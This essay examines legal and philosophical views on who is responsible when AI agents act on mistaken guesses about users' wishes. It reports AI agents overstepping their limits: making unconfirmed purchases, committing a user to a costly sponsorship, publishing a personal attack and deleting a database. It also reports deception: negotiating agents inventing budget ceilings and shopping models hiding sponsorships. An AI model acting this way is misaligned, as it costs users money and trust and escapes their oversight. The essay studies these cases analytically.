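These documents are weaker evidence about who should pay compensation. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic "ultimately responsible for Claude" to explain why Claude should trust the company more than it trusts others, not to promise payment. They add that businesses building on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

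OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects its models to fill in missing details autonomously when they act for users, while carefully controlling the effects. A provider that publishes such rules can hardly describe a model's guess as something that merely happened. The rules also give an injured user a standard to cite, although a company that expects to have its rules cited against it in court may publish vaguer ones.

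### How often agents ask

In experiments, agents often guess when they could ask the user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Most of the omissions occur in tasks that call for information. On those tasks, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs.

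A low rate does not necessarily break the developers' rules, because a poor answer to a request for information usually does little harm and the Model Spec allows a safe guess. The questions the models did ask are more troubling. Of the 609 questions, 53% were about something the user had already stated, 23% were unrelated to any requirement, and 24% were about something the user had omitted.

Asking did not reliably improve the result either. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in 10 of 33 cases, whereas agents working from the original request met the same requirements 61% of the time. On tasks that called for action, agents that asked succeeded in 14 of 20 cases. Across runs of the same task, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. This was partly because 9% of the replies agents received conflicted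 with the task.

The user's attitude to being consulted made a much larger difference. On action tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. Agents can evidently follow a user's preference about questions once they know it, and a provider could easily ask users for it.

The software around a model also affects whether an agent asks for information. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs different models inside different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and working instructions. The share of runs in which agents requested information varied about twice as much between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) as between models (3.9 points). When different companies make the model and the harness, the harness maker may have more influence over whether the agent asks. "The provider" can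 then refer to two companies, and each can blame the other.

*AM-Bench* also estimates that answering the agents' questions would raise the success rate by 15.3 points when the user's goal was unclear, but would do much less to stop agents from violating constraints. A provider that wants its agent to respect limits therefore cannot rely on questions alone.

Training can change how often an agent asks for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to recognize when a question is worth asking. In a test on both vague and complete instructions, it asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones, more than any other method tested. It also had the highest accuracy, 83.95%, in identifying which instructions needed a question. Some of the other methods asked at similar rates but differed widely in accuracy, so making an agent ask more often would not be enough.

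Before release, providers can test how a model handles incomplete requirements. *SWE-Clar* (2026), for instance, gives nine models the same 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, lets each model question a simulated client about what is missing, and scores the answers it obtains separately from the finished code. A company that skips such tests will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen its agent's guesses.

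### Intent without a mind

Foreseeing a kind of error is still different from intending an act. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never needed to find the intention in anyone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had been joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge to them.

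Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool the law uses to decide when promises bind, how much blame someone deserves and which risks call for stricter duties. The useful question about an AI system is then whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule. They propose that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system chose its own strategy
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
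- whether its design led people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour afterwards
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the people in it were.

A system could meet the threshold for a civil claim but not for a crime. Either way, it would not become a legal person, because the law would attribute its conduct to the people and companies behind it.

Two experiments support the factors on strategy and persistence. In the first, an agent had to build a web server with a login system despite missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it often changed its approach, but it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, two agents negotiated over a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost limits, and Gervais and Nay argue that companies should now expect such misrepresentation from agents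 sent to negotiate.

Both experiments gave the agents a stated goal, so the results show little about how agents infer unstated ones. But they do suggest that an agent that wrongly concludes its user wants to buy something may work around each obstacle to the purchase just as persistently.

The argument from agency law does not clearly favour the user. Gervais and Nay write that a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, bears more of the risk as the agent's discretion grows. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers is the principal, but Fowler may well be the principal when he sends Operator to find eggs.

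Gervais and Nay's case against providers is stronger under the law of civil wrongs, where a deliberate design choice can take the place of an intention to harm. They also suggest that when a company controls a system and cannot reconstruct what the system did, courts may draw conclusions against the company. This matters here because OpenAI was far better placed than Fowler to find out whether Operator had misread his wish or the checkout page. Gervais and Nay still divide responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy a system or build it into their work, and users, who decide whether and how to rely on it.

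### Responsibility for a kind of output

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reaches a similar conclusion from how machine learning works. In machine learning, a person sets a goal, called the objective function, and training finds the steps that a programmer would ordinarily write. Somebody therefore has to choose the system's goal before it can learn anything. People then make further choices about training data, safeguards and audience.

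Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer has shaped. A die's manufacturer chooses the die but not which number comes up. On this account, a provider can be liable for an output it did not intend if its deliberate decisions made that kind of output a foreseeable risk of the product.

This principle works well for the egg order. OpenAI did not choose to place the order with Instacart, but it had anticipated, tested for and tried to prevent unconfirmed purchases.

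The principle is only as precise as its description of the kind of output. If the description is "the agent sometimes misreads its user", every provider foresees it and is responsible for every wrong guess. Hilbert narrows the principle by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and whether the company gave adequate warning. A modest change could have given Operator a hard block on the payment page that only the user could lift. A wrong guess that leads to a slightly worse flight is harder to prevent through design.

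Hilbert thinks warnings can shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI had published its error rates, but in a technical document that few shoppers would read. If Fowler had seen a notice when he logged in to Instacart that Operator could now spend money and sometimes did so without asking, there would have been a much better reason to hold him responsible for leaving his desk.

Hilbert also assigns users a share of responsibility for their instructions, for ignoring warnings and for failing to correct a system that shows signs of going wrong. Each party's share depends on how specific its intention was and what it knew or should have known. Even if an output can be traced to a company's choices, the company's share may therefore be small.

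### The law on companies and their systems

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The customer, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this argument, saying that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

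The airline also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. This reasoning would help a user whose provider says the small print contained a warning.

*Moffatt* is a limited precedent. Small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind other courts. The chatbot also gave a customer false information on the airline's behalf, whereas a shopping agent acts for the customer and may misread what the customer wants.

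California has removed a similar excuse by statute. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

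The statute covers people who used the AI as well as those who developed it, so it does not place responsibility on the provider in particular. If Fowler's agent had harmed a stranger, neither he nor OpenAI could have used the excuse, and a court would still have had to divide the loss between them.

Product liability applies more directly to providers. American courts long treated software as information or a service, so the strict rules for defective products did not apply to it. Gervais and Nay describe a shift in recent cases towards examining how software is designed to behave. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was brought after the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, and a federal court in Florida allowed claims about the product's design to proceed. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, but it shows that a court can examine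 a chatbot's design without first deciding whether the chatbot has intentions.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software and AI systems as products, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

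The directive covers only some kinds of harm, including death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A user could have a claim if a robot arm acts on a wrong inference and burns them with hot tea, or if an agent deletes their family photographs. An unwanted purchase of eggs could not lead to a claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. The loss of Lemkin's database would probably not be covered either, since it held business data. The most common complaints about shopping agents therefore depend on contract and consumer law. The American ruling for Perplexity left open whether a provider could be liable on other grounds such as these.

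### Objections to provider responsibility

One objection is that a provider cannot be to blame for misjudging a wish that only the user knew. If Fowler had privately wanted Operator to buy the eggs, the same order would have counted as a success. Full provider liability could also encourage dishonesty, because anyone who regretted a purchase could say they had never wanted it.

The first part of this objection does not account for how often a provider can tell what its system doesn't know. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, sorts the details missing from a request into two kinds. The agent can learn stable habits, such as a usual order, from the user's past activity, but it has to ask about the circumstances of the present occasion, such as who is coming to dinner. If it guesses at those instead, the user has not misled it by being secretive.

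*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, classifies how an agent responds to a vague query. The agent may ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or answer as if nothing were missing. If it states the assumption before acting, the user has a chance to object. A traveller who reads that the agent will assume non-stop flights and tells it to go ahead has accepted that guess. The provider is most responsible when the agent gives no sign that it guessed.

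Written limits help with dishonest regret. OpenAI recommends recording the agreed scope in a structured form, with entries for the maximum cost, the permitted tools and a deadline. A court could then compare the purchase with the record instead of trying to establish what the user secretly wanted. The record would not settle disputes about taste, such as one over an ugly lamp bought within budget. The user's word would still be the main evidence in those cases.

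The objection about careless users is harder to answer. If providers paid for every wrong guess, users would have less reason to write clear requests or check results, and careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. The usual reply is to reduce compensation when the user was at fault, which AB316 permits and Hilbert recommends. This rule is sensible, but accepting it means abandoning the claim that the provider alone is responsible.

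The force of this objection depends largely on what counts as carelessness. Companies sell these agents as able to handle loose requests, so making one should not count as careless, but turning off confirmations after a clear warning should. The objection also has little force when the user cannot be more careful. For example, someone who speaks through a decoder cannot produce clearer brain signals by taking more care.

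Finally, critics say that a liable provider would protect itself by making its assistants ask constantly. A company that is liable for wrong guesses but not for its users' lost time does have a reason to ask too often. But present incentives are skewed too, because a company that bears neither loss has a reason to ask too seldom. Questions annoy its customers, and the losses from wrong guesses fall on someone else.

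Having the system constantly ask users questions would also be a poor defence for a provider. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks with missing information, found that results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. If courts gave little weight to habitual approvals, collecting more of them would do little to protect the provider.

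A liable provider could instead make wrong guesses less harmful. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. The model offers to archive the emails, so the user can recover them, and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing. The user answers once rather than confirming dozens of actions, and can undo most mistakes.

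If an act cannot be made reversible, a provider might withdraw the feature. A shopper would lose little if an agent stopped at the checkout, but a person who relies on a decoder to speak would lose much more if its maker, fearing liability, required them to confirm every word.

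## The view that responsibility follows what was delegated

On the middle view, the user is responsible for an act within the delegated task. If the act falls outside that task, the user can disown it, and whoever overstepped bears the loss.

People who hold this view usually borrow from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. These rules developed because people could not attend to all their business in person or give instructions that covered every situation. In the United States the rules are mostly judge-made, and courts widely treat the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) as an authoritative summary. It defines agency as beginning when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control.

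### Actual and apparent authority

Whether a principal has to honour what an agent did depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. Authority is express if the principal stated it and implied if the agent has to infer it. Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a collection of legal textbooks, illustrates the limits with a customer who orders a brake repair. The customer does not need to approve each turn of the wrench, but has not authorized a laboratory to develop new brakes.

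Apparent authority depends on what the third party believes. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president and a business card, it may have to honour a large contract that this person signs, even if it had privately forbidden them to sign it. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the third party's belief must be reasonable and trace back to something the principal said or did.

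| Agent's authority | Example | Must the principal honour the deal? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | The agent uses the courier the principal named | Yes | The principal |
| Implied | The agent picks a courier because the principal named none | Yes | The principal |
| Apparent only | A vice-president signs a contract the company had privately forbidden | Yes | The principal pays the third party and can claim the loss from the agent |
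| None | A stranger claims to be buying for a company | No, unless the company approves the deal afterwards (ratification) | The third party can claim its loss from the supposed agent |

The company in the third row chose to work through a representative and gave that person the title. That is a reason to hold it responsible, though the result may look harsh because the company had said no. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets people act through agents but makes sure they bear the consequences of that choice.

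An AI agent's own assurance that its user has approved a purchase would not create apparent authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that such a relationship "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". A working login and a saved card come from the user, and they could reassure a shop much as a business card does. The doctrine still fits awkwardly, because it assumes the shop believes it is dealing with a representative. Instacart had no sign that anyone but Fowler was ordering the eggs. When a shop cannot tell that an agent is involved, the electronic contracting rules are a better basis for holding the user to the order.

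### The overnight package

Riedl and Desai give the example of a document that has to arrive by 10 a.m. the next day. The principal tells a human agent to spend up to $100 on delivery but doesn't name a service. The US Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. The agent picks UPS because of recent problems with the mail. The principal pays the $95 because the choice is reasonable and within the limit.

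If the agent instead spends $150, and the extra $50 is outside the agent's authority, the principal owes only the $100 she allowed and the agent has to pay the rest.

The result changes if the principal sets no limit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. It has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, but the employer says only that it is urgent. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to choose FedEx, and the employer has to pay the full $150. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it, even ones the principal later regrets.

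Agency law already lets people act on inferred wishes. An action based on a wrong guess can still be authorized, because the test is whether the agent's belief about what the principal wanted was reasonable at the time. The principal's words or conduct can support that belief. For example, a human helper who sees someone reaching for a cup may reasonably pass it to them.

The belief does have to rest on what this particular principal said or did, which matters for AI agents because they infer wishes partly from how other people behave. Even if most people who ask about eggs want to buy some, their habits are not something Fowler said or did. An agent can use common practice to interpret a vague request, but not to assume a request the user never made.

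If the user instead gives the $100 limit to an AI agent, and it books the $150 courier with her saved card, the courier still gets $150. But there is no longer a person who owes the other $50, because software has no money and nobody can sue it. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

The user is also in a worse position than a principal whose human agent paid the courier out of pocket. That principal could refuse to repay the last $50. An AI agent spends the user's money directly, so she is already $50 short and has to find someone to claim it from.

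Shops also lose protection when the agent is a program. A shop could sue a human agent who acted without authority for its loss. If the agent had concealed that there was a principal, the shop could hold the agent to the contract. Neither claim is possible against a program. The threat of such claims also keeps human agents careful, but Desai and Riedl point out that software does not worry about penalties as a person does.

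The provider is the obvious replacement for the missing person, but agency law does not automatically make it liable for the $50, and its terms of service may disclaim responsibility for mistakes. Supporters of the delegation view therefore need another rule that makes the provider pay.

### The duty of loyalty

An agent can stay within the principal's limits and still cheat the principal. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. An AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty.

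That duty requires agents to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, and to take no secret profit from it. A human agent who broke it could have to hand over the commission and compensate the principal for the extra $25. The user of an AI agent may never find out that she has a claim. She can see from a $150 courier bill that the agent broke a $100 limit, but if she never saw the cheaper offer, a $450 receipt looks like a success.

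The duty of loyalty also limits how an agent may fill gaps in an instruction. According to the Restatement's commentary, this general duty spares principals from listing everything an agent may and may not do. An agent who can't tell which of two record players a buyer would prefer may have to guess, but must not choose one because it earns the agent a commission.

Sometimes the conflict involves no profit. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent that pays $350 for a record player available elsewhere for $300, because the more expensive seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favours that cause. Some users would gladly pay the extra $50, but if a user would not, the agent has spent their money on a value its provider chose. Desai and Riedl treat this as a failure of loyalty too.

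Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes tests of 23 language models that gave shopping recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when the business secretly instructed them to. A user could still have refused these recommendations, but an agent that also makes the purchase removes that chance.

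### The Davos sponsorship

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

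Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses this case to propose a framework for tort law. Yao separates control over the end from control over the means. Heyneman chose the end, which was access to Davos, and the agent chose to buy a sponsorship as the means. A court would look at the log of the interaction and ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a person give the system an overall goal?
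- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step?
- Did the step fall within the permissions granted to the agent?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without confirmation?

If the log shows that the agent agreed to the sponsorship to get Heyneman into Davos, the agent used an unauthorized means to an authorized end. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor. Someone who asks for a result and leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable if those methods are wrongful. By this reasoning, a general request for access should not commit the user to a five-figure payment. The developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent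 blanket authority to pay.

This view would lead to much the same conclusion about the egg purchase, because buying eggs is an understandable step after looking for eggs to have delivered, but the user hadn't approved it.

If nothing in the log connects the user's goal to the harm, Yao would assign the user no responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. One example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Yao compares this to what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the job for their own purposes and the employer is not liable.

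A single incident can include both kinds of failure. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about the work, and had not reviewed the post. Yao would judge the instructions, the writing of the attack and its publication separately. This is more accurate than giving the whole incident one label, because the operator clearly authorized blogging but, on this account, never asked for an attack.

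The framework's main advantage is that a court can check whether anyone showed Heyneman the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it, instead of having to find out what he wanted. However, the provider usually controls the logs and may have reason to keep poor ones. Yao argues that missing or selectively kept records should count against whoever controlled them. Courts should also give more weight to recorded actions and approvals than to an agent's written reasoning, which Cheong and colleagues warn is not a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

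The contractor comparison has two weaknesses. It concerns liability for wrongful acts, while Heyneman's problem was a promise to pay. Hiring a contractor also doesn't release people from contracts the contractor had authority to make, so the organizers' claim would depend on what Heyneman had said or done to make them believe the agent had authority.

The comparison also doesn't explain why the developer should pay. A human contractor is liable for their own wrongful methods, but software can't be, so Yao likens the developer to a business that gives a contractor dangerous tools without adequate restraints. This is a sensible argument about product safety, but it goes beyond delegation. The limits of the delegated task can show that Heyneman doesn't owe the money, but they don't establish who does.

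### A presumption of authorization

Agency law can also help decide what an AI agent may access. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Perplexity's favour depended on its Assistant working through the user's own browser. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, Wu objects that agents are moving to their providers' servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If legality depends on where the agent runs, the same task could be lawful with one product and hacking with another.

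Wu proposes that courts presume that a provider inherits its user's authorization to enter a website. That authorization would cover only the delegated task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. The website's owner could overcome the presumption by showing that a visit served the provider's own ends, such as gathering material for a separate commercial project through the user's login.

Wu's argument rests partly on ordinary agency principles, under which an account holder's rights extend, in narrower form, to those who act for her. Wu also relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant ran a licence plate search for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and department policy limited only his purpose. Wu argues that a website's objection to a particular kind of software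 similarly limits how a customer enters, not whether she may. The anti-hacking statute is also a criminal law, so people need to be able to tell in advance what it forbids, and a user usually can't see which machine her agent is running on.

This presumption would help with the case the Ninth Circuit's reasoning left unclear, in which an agent uses a saved login to open a second shop's site that the user never mentioned. Under Wu's approach, the provider inherits the user's right to access that site unless the visit served the provider's own business.

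Wu's two limits can conflict when an agent guesses wrong in good faith. The visit may fall outside the delegated task, so the provider should have no inherited right to make it. Yet the presumption can be overcome only by showing that the provider was pursuing its own ends, which it was not. Wu appears to accept that such a visit stays authorized. That is reasonable for a law against hacking, since visiting a shop by mistake is very different from breaking in, but it would be a poor rule for deciding who pays for what the agent buys there.

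Purchases that earn the provider a commission are harder to classify by Wu's main question, which is whose errand the agent was running. An agent that steers its user to the $450 seller is running both the user's errand and the provider's.

### Who the legal agent would be

The most basic objection to this approach is that a legal agent has to be a person. Powell notes that the Restatement requires this of both principal and agent. Agency also begins with an agreement, and software cannot agree to anything. It cannot owe a duty of loyalty in the legal sense either, though its developers can train it to behave as if it did.

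A defender of the approach can reply that the provider is the agent, since a company can make agreements, owe duties and be sued. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper written for a 2026 conference, shows that this works for some products and not for others:

- If a user asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flight, there is no agency, because the search doesn't affect a third party.
- If an airline's own AI agent books the flight, the user is at best the third party, because the system acts for the airline.
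- If the coding tool Cursor updates a user's blog, it works under the user's name, and the paper again finds no agency.
- If a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book to publishers, the agency itself could be the author's agent.

In the publishing example, the AI could not be the literary agency's sub-agent either, because a sub-agent has to be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the agency's. The paper concludes that the company is the only plausible agent and would have to take full responsibility for what the AI does.

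The egg purchase fits none of these examples well. Operator worked under Fowler's name, as Cursor does for the blogger, but it also committed him to a deal with a third party, as a human agent might.

American litigation offers some support for treating a provider as an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination claim against a company that sells AI hiring software rests partly on an agency theory. Chang (2026) argues that the theory is based on the Restatement, not on federal guidance on AI hiring, which the government has since withdrawn. The case concerns software that businesses use to assess other people, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a shopping agent's provider is the shopper's agent.

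Even if a provider can be a legal agent, an AI agent may have several providers. Cheong and colleagues point out that one company may train the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may build the program that gives it tools and instructions. The user's request is only one influence on what the system does. In the courier example, the model might have misjudged how urgent the package was, while the program around it lacked a spending cap. The user could not inspect the model or the program to learn which fault caused the loss.

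The number of parties does not by itself defeat this view, because human agents also work through firms and sub-agents, and the law treats these arrangements as a chain of principal-agent pairs. But with AI, many of the links are missing. The user typically has no contract with most of the companies involved, and the one she does deal with may use its terms to cap its liability or require arbitration.

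Cheong and colleagues also doubt that rules about employees can be applied to software. Courts decide whether an employee was still on the job partly by looking for personal motives or failings such as drunkenness, which AI agents do not have. This is a serious problem for Yao's comparison of a drifting chatbot to an employee on a frolic. Wu uses the comparison more safely by applying it to the provider, a company with interests of its own.

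Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous, because an AI agent that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever its user asked could help that user harm other people. Some divided loyalty is therefore desirable, and the objection to the $450 purchase has to be narrower. A provider may limit what an agent does for its user in order to protect others, but it should not secretly profit at the user's expense.

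### Agency law as a guide for design

Desai and Riedl accept most of these objections. They argue that agency law should guide the treatment of AI agents "only by analogy", by describing the harms to avoid and the goals to meet. Engineers can then prevent those harms in ways that would not work on people.

A spending limit is the clearest example. A human agent told to spend no more than $100 can exceed the limit and owe the difference later. If the payment system refuses any charge above $100, an AI agent cannot book a $150 courier, and nobody owes the extra $50. Desai and Riedl also describe a historian who asks an AI agent to acquire references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed to $24 million, and her card company declines the charge.

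A credit limit stops a $24 million mistake but not a $150 courier or a $31.43 egg order. For smaller errors, Desai and Riedl rely on purchase alerts and on payment rules that let customers dispute charges. A specific cap would catch more of these errors, but only if the user thinks to set one. Implied authority is harder to program because it has no fixed dollar limit. The assistant with the urgent document could reasonably spend $150 on a courier but might not have been able to justify $600.

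They expect the systems that connect businesses online to add further protection. Online shops often let other programs place orders through an application programming interface (API), which accepts only requests in a set format and can require proof of identity and payment. Shops could also refuse orders from agents that cause too many returns. These controls are weaker against agents that use an ordinary website as a person would, which is how Operator bought the eggs.

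To address conflicts of interest, Desai and Riedl propose that developers train their models to value loyalty and to disclose when they are acting for someone. Companies could then test whether an agent favours sellers that pay its provider. Testing would be more useful than relying on users to notice, because a tester can see both the $425 offer and the $450 one.

Desai and Riedl's most useful suggestion for inferred wishes is that an agent explain its plan before doing anything irreversible. Before booking a courier for the urgent package, the agent could tell the user that it intends to pay FedEx $150 because she stressed speed and set no price limit. She could then approve the plan or add a limit, and the agent would be following an express instruction instead of a guess about her wishes. Desai and Riedl warn that an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. That matters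 less here than in a later investigation, because a user who approves a $150 courier has authorized the price even if the stated reason is inaccurate.

None of these measures determines who owes the $50 when they fail. Desai and Riedl say the companies behind AI agents should be responsible for their products, and they oppose treating software as a legal person because companies could use that status to avoid responsibility. But they focus on preventing losses and say much less about how a user would recover them.

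Cheong and colleagues suggest that legislatures assign duties to each company in the chain. They cite the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which coordinates the responsibilities of investment advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. They also suggest strict liability for some kinds of harm and presumptions against companies that hold the relevant evidence. A user who is $50 short will not sue three companies to find out whose setting caused the mistake. A statute could let her claim the money from the company she dealt with and leave that company to recover it from the others.

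## The view that no one is fully responsible

Some philosophers think that when a machine causes harm by acting on its own wrong guess, sometimes no one meets the usual conditions for blame. They call this a responsibility gap. A statute can make a company refund a $50 overspend without settling whether anyone deserves blame for it.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the source of the term, starts with ordinary machines. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of a machine passes this control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

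No manual can specify how a machine will behave if it keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. No operator gave the lift a bad command. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method, but learning by trial and error inevitably produces some errors, and the lift has changed its own settings since it was supplied.

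Applied to a wrong guess about what a user wants, the argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The user does not control how the system interprets them, and cannot foresee what it will conclude.
3. The provider designs the system but cannot foresee or control the particular guess, which depends on a user and a situation it has never encountered.
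4. The system itself is not a fit subject of blame.
5. A wrong guess can therefore do harm for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias focuses on the people around the machine and does not argue for step 4. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for it on the legal ground that an AI lacks legal personhood and the intent or capacity that guilt requires. It concludes that an AI agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible. A similar moral reason is that blaming someone partly means demanding that they understand what they did and care about it. The Replit agent's fluent confession was no evidence that it could do either.

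Step 3 is easier to attack. OpenAI could not have predicted the incident with Fowler's eggs, but it had measured how often its model skipped a confirmation. Matthias anticipates this reply but argues that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not guarantee against errors, and so does not establish who is responsible for one. This argument seems too hasty, because Hilbert's principle allows a company to be at fault for a foreseeable kind of error without predicting the particular case.

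The argument is more convincing when the provider has taken every reasonable precaution. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. A healthy patient diagnosed with cancer suffers real harm, but the harm results from a sensible choice.

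Shopping agents also differ from the lift because their underlying model usually stops learning before release. The provider can therefore test the same model that customers will use, though not on every request and every website. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an AI agent. But as Rathkopf's comparison with cars showed, drivers can be to blame for a crash even though they lack complete control of their brakes.

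### Brain signals and shared control

Writers on brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) have greatly strengthened the second step of the argument. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, trace the gap to the user and the computer sharing control, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced a movement. The user cannot inspect how the algorithm classifies brain signals, and the classification is always somewhat uncertain. The user usually bears the consequences of the algorithm's mistakes, but a bystander can also be harmed, for example when a wheelchair hits them.

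*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two men who each punch someone called Alex during an argument and then say they didn't mean to. Sam used his own arm, so few people would believe him. Bob has a robotic arm that he moves by vividly imagining the movement. He may have pictured a punch involuntarily, or the decoder may have mistaken one signal for another. A hazy intention might even resemble a command closely enough to trigger the arm when every part of the system is working.

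Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, argues that a brain implant could carry out an action its user was only considering. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from the company Neuralink, plays computer chess by imagining where the cursor should go. A player who uses her hands can picture a pawn on d3, then on d4, without moving it. But imagining a move and intending it produce overlapping brain activity, and neuroscientists know of no signal that reliably separates them. Mehta would call a move that the user was only considering, but the implant played, voluntary but unintentional. Mehta does not report that Arbaugh's implant has played one.

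Better prediction may widen the responsibility gap. Giving a BCI constant commands is tiring, so engineers hope to build devices that predict what the user wants and start the movement themselves. In *Doing Things with Thoughts*, Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) call it somewhat paradoxical that the devices that work best for patients may do so by removing the user's own act of starting the movement. They doubt that a movement counts as the user's action at all if the user neither starts nor guides it and can only stop it.

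### Acts without bodily movement

BCIs also expose a problem in the criminal law's definition of an act. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, defines an act as "a bodily movement", and the movement has to be voluntary. German legal scholars similarly define an act as a bodily movement controlled by the will. But someone steering a machine with a BCI may not move at all. Read literally, these definitions would mean that a paralysed person who deliberately attacked someone with a distant robot had not acted.

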